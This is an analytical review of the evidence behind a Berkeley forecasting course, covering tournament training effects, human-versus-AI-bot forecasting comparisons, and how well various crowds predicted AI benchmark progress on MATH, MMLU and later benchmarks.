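The best evidence on forecasting leaderboards comes from a much larger contest, a tournament among five university groups sponsored from 2011 by IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services. The Good Judgment Project, run by Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and others, won. It paid forecasters who answered enough questions a flat fee regardless of accuracy, and showed them leaderboards of the top 10% in their experimental group. If the leaders had mostly been lucky gamblers, they should have fallen back towards the average the next year. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues,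 2014) found no sign of this. However, the project had put the leaders into elite teams by then, which could have hidden some of the fall. Every experimental group had a leaderboard, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been more honest without one.

### What an hour of training did

The course's evidence that students can learn to forecast comes largely from the same tournament. Hernandez and Ding told students that an hour of Tetlock's training had improved forecasts by 14% relative to a control group. The training was actually slightly shorter, and its effect over the whole tournament was somewhat smaller.

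In the first year, Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to nine groups. Volunteers received either no training or about 45 minutes of training in imagining scenarios or in probability. The probability module taught people to look for reference classes, average several estimates, extrapolate trends and watch for overconfidence, which is close to a summary of the Berkeley syllabus. Volunteers worked alone, alone but able to see other people's forecasts, or in teams. Both kinds of training improved forecasts, and probability training improved them more.

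Only the probability module continued into the second year, when each of the four ordinary groups below had slightly more than 200 people. The 60 "superforecasters" were the top 2% from the first year. The figures are average Brier scores on the doubled scale, where 0 is perfect and answering 50% to every yes/no question scores 0.5.

| Second-year group | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
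|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Training cut the error by 8 or 9% for people working alone, and working in a team helped more. The superforecasters were far ahead of everyone else, but the project had selected them for being good at forecasting, so we can't tell from the table how much of their lead came from talent and how much from working together.

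*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) followed the training over all four years of the tournament. The training lasted less than an hour and improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% over the control group. The 14% in the course notes is above this range. Individual comparisons in the first year reached 14%, but "about a tenth" would have been a fairer summary.

This is strong evidence by the standards of the field, because the volunteers were randomly assigned, the questions were about real events, and the benefit lasted for months. *Better forecasting*, a chapter of online course notes, reports limited evidence that teaching people about their biases improves decisions, and calls this training a rare exception.

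There are still reasons for caution. The volunteers all had bachelor's degrees and took about two hours of tests before starting, so they were unusually keen. Chang and colleagues analyzed only those who attempted more than 30 questions in a year, which could distort the comparison if training affected who kept going. They also couldn't tell which parts of the training worked, and called for research to find out. Such research would be particularly useful for a course that spends weeks on reference classes and weeks on combining forecasts.

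### Calibration in two hours, and the CIA analysts

Hernandez and Ding also cite Douglas Hubbard's finding that most people can become calibrated in about two hours. They give no sample size or comparison group, so the claim is hard to assess, but it is plausible for exercises like the class's first calibration worksheet.

Calibration is also the easier part of forecasting. About 70% of yes/no questions on Metaculus end in "no", so someone who gave every such question a 30% chance of "yes" would be roughly calibrated without reading any of them. They would score about 0.21, and could improve only by learning which events were more likely than others. The tournament's probability training improved that ability as well as calibration, so it is better evidence for the course than Hubbard's two hours of training.

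The notes' boldest claim is that Tetlock put his most accurate forecasters into teams that beat CIA analysts who had access to classified information. The experiment by Mellers and colleagues doesn't test this, because its comparison groups were other volunteers. Even if the claim is true, it is weak evidence about the effect of teaching. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) attributes the project's win over the crowd's simple average to training, teams and prediction markets, the selection of top talent, and algorithms for combining forecasts. A course can provide training and teamwork, but it can't admit only the top 2% of a large pool. Hernandez and Ding told the class that with deliberate practice many of them could reach the level of the elite teams, but these studies provide no evidence that many could.

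### Did the Berkeley students improve?

In August 2024, a commenter on *Jacob Steinhardt's forecasting course lecture notes* asked what evidence supported the approach and how much more accurate students could expect to become. Vasco Grilo, who had posted the link, tagged Steinhardt in case he wanted to answer. As of July 2026, Steinhardt had not replied in the thread.

Berkeley doesn't appear to have published any measurement of whether students got better. Comparing the class average with individual students shows that averaging works, but it would work in an untrained class too. Students' scores in the weekly competition wouldn't be enough to show whether they improved, because a gym question in week three and an election question in week twelve aren't equally hard. Comparing those scores with the instructors' could help, since both groups answered the same questions and students who were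 learning should have closed some of the gap. A better test would give the same questions to similar students who hadn't taken the course. Even then, a 10% effect would be hard to detect in a class of about 60, since the tournament had around 200 people in each group.

Teachers had scored students' probabilities before the Berkeley course. *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education* (Bickel, 2010) describes multiple-choice exams in which students give a probability to every answer. Such exams test both what students know and how well they judge their own knowledge. Giving a version at the start and end of term would have been an easy way to measure calibration at Berkeley.

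The evidence for the course is indirect. Its methods closely resemble a short training that worked in a large randomized experiment, and it adds months of practice and feedback. It would be surprising if students gained nothing, but it is unknown whether a semester helps them much more than the first hour does.

### Competition from machines

The value of the skill also depends on whether software can forecast as well. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots on 99 questions. The score for each question was 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the professionals' probability for the true outcome to the bots'. The professionals led by 1.25 points per question, which means they typically gave the true outcome about 1% more probability than the bots did. That lead is too small to distinguish from a tie. In the second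 quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points, or about 22% more probability.

Individually, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot. They had three days for each question, while the bots had an hour and a half. But the bots used models no newer than GPT-5.4, and better models have come out since, so the professionals' small lead may well be gone.

The bots in Metaculus's standard setup use methods similar to those taught in the Berkeley course. They are instructed to work out what happens if nothing changes, describe a way each answer could come about, and give extra weight to the status quo. Each bot usually makes five forecasts and combines them, much as Steinhardt advises students to think of a number several times and take the average. When forecasts were averaged across bots, teams of up to ten performed about equally well, but adding weaker bots beyond that made the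 teams worse.

So for a well-specified question about public events, a trained human may no longer offer much that a good bot can't. People can still add something when their errors differ from the bot's. Steinhardt's research group built a forecasting system from language models and found that averaging its forecasts with those of a human crowd gave better Brier scores than either achieved alone. The averaging inequality doesn't guarantee that the average will beat both, so the crowd's forecasts and the system's must each have contained useful information that the other's lacked.

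## What did the course have to do with forecasts of AI progress?

The course and Steinhardt's AI forecasts used many of the same methods, but they were separate projects. In August 2021, months before the first class met, his research group set up a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Four of his research students (Alex Wei, Collin Burns, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Dan Hendrycks) designed the questions, and Hypermind's forecasters answered them. In *Forecasting AI overview*, a guide to his posts on the subject, Steinhardt lists the contest first and mentions the class only as a place to learn about forecasting in general.

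The course had some overlap with forecasts of AI progress. Denain later co-wrote chapters of the lecture notes. When Steinhardt scored the contest's first year, in July 2022, he pointed readers to his class notes on how good forecasters work.

It is less clear whether students ever forecast AI benchmarks themselves. Berkeley's catalogue lists scientific progress among the topics they practised forecasting. The surviving worksheets and slides have questions about gyms, club tables and basketball, but none is known to cover MATH or MMLU, the contest's two best-known benchmarks. Homework could still have included a question about AI benchmarks. In 2024, students could also earn points by suggesting questions for the class competition, according to the slides for *Base Rates and Reference Classes*.

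### The contest and its outcomes

The contest had six questions, each with a $5,000 prize pool funded by Open Philanthropy. Two were about how much computing power different countries and organizations would use. The other four were about the best score any AI system would reach on a benchmark by June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Forecasters gave a probability distribution over possible scores, and Hypermind paid them by a formula close to a proper scoring rule. With 60 to 70 participants, the average payout was only about $20 per person for each benchmark and year.

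MATH consists of free-response problems from high school math competitions. The best model scored 6.9% in 2021. Computer science undergraduates had scored between 40% and 90%, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exams in subjects from high school to professional level, on which random guessing scores about 25%. The other two benchmarks tested video recognition and the classification of images subtly altered to fool the model.

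The forecasters expected MATH scores to reach about 52% by 2025. Steinhardt found this surprisingly high, but Google's model Minerva had scored 50.3% by June 2022. The table shows median forecasts by Hypermind and by Metaculus, which opened its own versions of the questions in July 2022.

| June 30 of | MATH forecasts | MATH outcome | MMLU forecasts | MMLU outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Hypermind 2021: 12.7% | 50.3% | Hypermind 2021: 57.1% | 67.5% |
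| 2023 | Hypermind 2021: 21%; Hypermind 2022: 64.1%; Metaculus 2022: 74% | 69.6% | Hypermind 2022: 72.5% | 86.4% |
| 2024 | Hypermind 2021: 31%; Metaculus 2022: 83% | No official figure | Metaculus 2022: 88% | No official figure |
| 2025 | Hypermind 2021: 52%; Metaculus 2022: 88% | At least 94.8% | Metaculus 2022: 93% | Above 90% |

The last two rows are incomplete because nobody seems to have published official outcomes. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) and *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* (2022) closed in June 2025 and were still unresolved that autumn. The 94.8% comes from a separate Metaculus question, Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), which covered the best score before 2025. The best score to date can't go down, so the June 2025 figure should be at least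 as high. Both benchmarks are now close to saturated, and researchers have moved on to harder ones.

The outcomes depended heavily on the resolution rules. Google published Minerva's result on June 30, 2022, the day the first questions resolved, and Steinhardt heard that the timing was a coincidence. Until then, the record on the MATH benchmark was about 7%. If Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high, although the forecast for 2023 would still have been far off.

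The 2023 figure also depended on which results counted. It came from an OpenAI paper, *Let's Verify Step by Step*. The paper's best method scored about ten points higher but used training data that the contest didn't allow. Weeks later, a version of GPT-4 that could run code reached 84.3%. Someone involved in the benchmark objected to counting such results, because a program can solve many competition problems by trying every possible answer.

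### Were the forecasters bad, or was progress surprising?

In the first year, the MATH and MMLU results were far above the forecasts, and both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The other two results were closer, with video recognition slightly above its forecast (75.3% against 73.0%) and the altered-image test slightly below (66.6% against 70.4%). If the intervals had been calibrated and the questions independent, two or more misses out of four would have happened about 5% of the time. But improvements in language models drove both the MATH and MMLU results, so the two misses were not fully independent. The size of the MATH error is stronger evidence of a problem with the forecasts than the number of misses.

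Steinhardt considered three possible explanations for the forecasters' errors: the prizes were small, the forecasters may not have known much about AI, and Hypermind's interface limited how wide their distributions could be. Eli Lifland, one of the participants, wrote in 2021 that he wanted nearly all his forecasts to be substantially wider than the interface allowed. After the results came in, he thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that a better interface would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval. He was about 90% sure that the MATH result, 50.3%, would still have been above his 95th percentile.

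Another forecast avoided most of these problems. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and an interest in AI, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026, using a tool that allowed any distribution. By June 2022, the score was already around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026. The interface and the prizes therefore probably don't explain most of the error on MATH, though the interface may explain a good part of the smaller error on MMLU.

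Steinhardt also argued that the median machine-learning researcher would have done even worse. He had expected less progress than the forecasters did, and he believed that most of his colleagues expected less than he did. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. But hardly any researchers had written down forecasts, so his claim was based mostly on impressions. A year later he partly changed his mind, after AI experts who made formal forecasts did better than generalists. He suggested that people may think harder about a recorded forecast than about a casual remark, and that experts who volunteer forecasts may be better than average.

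### Steinhardt's own forecasts

In July 2022, Steinhardt and his research group spent an hour forecasting MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023. They listed considerations, looked up facts and made forecasts, then discussed and revised them, much as students did in the course. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, his account of the exercise, is probably the best example of the course's methods applied to AI.

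He began with the trend on MATH, which he put at 2.9 points a month. Extending it for a year gives 85.1%. But progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after an early leap, so he guessed that MATH scores would rise at 60% of their earlier rate, which gives 71%.

He then looked at how people might improve on Minerva. The model attempted each problem many times and submitted its most common answer, which added almost 17 points over a single attempt. For a smaller version of Minerva, at least 68% of problems had a correct solution among 256 attempts, so a better way of choosing among them could add as much as 25 points. More training data, better prompts and larger models could also raise the score. Assuming a large company tried to improve the score, he forecast a median gain of 21 points, which again gives 71%.

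Steinhardt also estimated the chance that a year would pass with no progress on MATH. He counted six leading language-model papers since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such papers arrive at random at that average rate, the chance of a year with none is e^−1.7, or 18%. For papers specifically on mathematics he guessed a rate of 1.1 a year, which gives 33%. Multiplying the two gives 6% if they are independent. But he thought quiet years for the two kinds of paper would tend to coincide, and that some teams might not test on MATH, so he raised his estimate to 12%.

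He combined all this by intuition and got a median of 71%, then raised it to 73% because the Metaculus crowd forecast was 74%. His 80% interval was 55% to 90%. The outcome, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his forecast.

For MMLU, he noticed that the record holder, DeepMind's Chinchilla, was weaker than Minerva on science and mathematics. A model with the strengths of both would score 74.2%, compared with Chinchilla's 67.5%. He got 85% by extending the trend from 74.2% at a slightly slower rate, and 79.2% by adding up likely improvements. His final median forecast was 82%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, which was at the 66th percentile of his forecast.

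In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. Most of the improvements he had listed for MATH did happen, but he had forgotten that new models would train on more data and that a new model can be worse than an old one in some respects. The record-setting model's final training included far less specialized mathematics than Minerva's. He attributes 18 points of gain to various causes, although the score rose 19.3 points, from 50.3% to 69.6%. The breakdown is his guess, since OpenAI had published little about how it trained GPT-4.

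These are only two questions, and Steinhardt was to judge any unclear result on MATH. He admitted it was "perhaps a bit sketchy" to both make and resolve the forecast, but the outcomes were clear enough that it probably made no difference.

### Comparing the crowds

Steinhardt ranked the Metaculus crowd roughly level with himself or slightly ahead, and Hypermind last. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH in their updated 2022 forecasts, but their median for MMLU was 72.5%. A month before their forecasts closed, Steinhardt had said publicly that he thought a simple combination of two existing models could score higher. The outcome was again far outside their forecast distribution. A participant in both contests thought that Hypermind's traders were less informed, and that seeing the current score had anchored some of them too low.

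The participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Karger and colleagues ran in 2022 with 169 AI experts, other specialists and superforecasters, came between the two. The tournament had asked about 2024 and 2030, so Steinhardt couldn't score its forecasts directly in August 2023. He used the latest Metaculus forecasts as a stand-in for the truth and judged that the AI experts had done better than the superforecasters, though their ranges were too narrow. His 95th percentile for the MATH benchmark in 2024 was 97.5%, compared with the experts' 95%. He attributed the difference mainly to having practiced calibration more, which is the closest he comes to crediting his forecasts to skills the course taught.

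The tournament's organizers later scored the forecasts against real outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI progress that occurred.

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
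| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Steinhardt's ranking held up on these questions, but it doesn't extend to forecasting in general. Over all 38 resolved questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both expected clean-energy technology to advance faster than it did.

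### Did forecasters learn to expect more?

By 2025, at least one group's forecasts had come much closer to the actual results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores a survey in which 421 people predicted the best year-end results on five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
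| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, and one was too high. The largest miss was on Cybench, where some respondents had expected companies to avoid reporting high scores that might suggest their models were dangerous. Respondents also forecast that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

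These results are not enough to conclude that forecasters in general had learned from 2022. The organizers recruited mostly through their own newsletter and social media, and half the respondents expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Such a group might also have forecast progress on MATH well in 2021. The forecasts also covered only one year, while those in the Hypermind contest covered up to four.

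Other forecasters continued to underestimate AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, a later panel gave low median forecasts for a hard programming benchmark. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on it soon after the survey closed. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster found by early March 2026 that one of their mid-January predictions, about the length of software tasks AI could do, was clearly too conservative.

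Forecasters haven't always underestimated AI progress. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites an analysis of 64 AI questions that had resolved on Metaculus by July 2021. The analysis found weak evidence that forecasters had expected too much progress.

### Which of the course's methods would have helped?

A forecast of no change would have been badly wrong on MATH, because it predicts a score of 6.9% for every year. But across the tournament's 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat either a "no change" rule or a simple extension of the current trend, partly because many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. A forecaster who learned from such questions to predict little change would have been poorly prepared to forecast AI benchmarks.

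Extending the trend would have predicted MMLU scores well. Steinhardt estimated progress at 1.2 points a month. Starting from Chinchilla's 67.5% in March 2022, 15 more months at that rate give 85.5%, less than a point below GPT-4's score. On MATH, a trend line was of little use in 2021 because the benchmark was new. A year later there was a trend, but a straight line gave 85.1%, 15 points too high. Adjusting for the slowdown on other benchmarks removed nearly all of that error.

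A reference class of other new benchmarks might have been the most useful tool in 2021. One commenter on the first year's results pointed to LAMBADA, an older language benchmark on which scores had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Scores on MATH rose in a very similar way. The example is easier to find in hindsight, and a fair reference class would include benchmarks on which scores stayed low. Even so, it would have been a good reason to give a score above 50% on MATH more than a tiny probability.

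Forecasters could also have left more room for techniques they hadn't thought of. MATH is a good example of the overlooked considerations that *Course Overview* warns about, since much of Minerva's gain came from having the model write out its reasoning several times and taking the most common answer. Steinhardt drew the same lesson from his 2023 results, calling them a reminder of the value of considering "other" options.

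The tournament's superforecasters made a more obvious version of this mistake. In the first round, around July 2022, their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, barely above the score Minerva had already achieved. Steinhardt thought this was because they had missed the Minerva result. They raised their forecasts in the second round, which suggests that looking up the current record would have helped them more than a better statistical method.

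Averaging helped in the tournament, where the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. It couldn't correct the 2021 forecasts for MATH, because those from the Hypermind crowd, Lifland and Samotsvety were all far too low.
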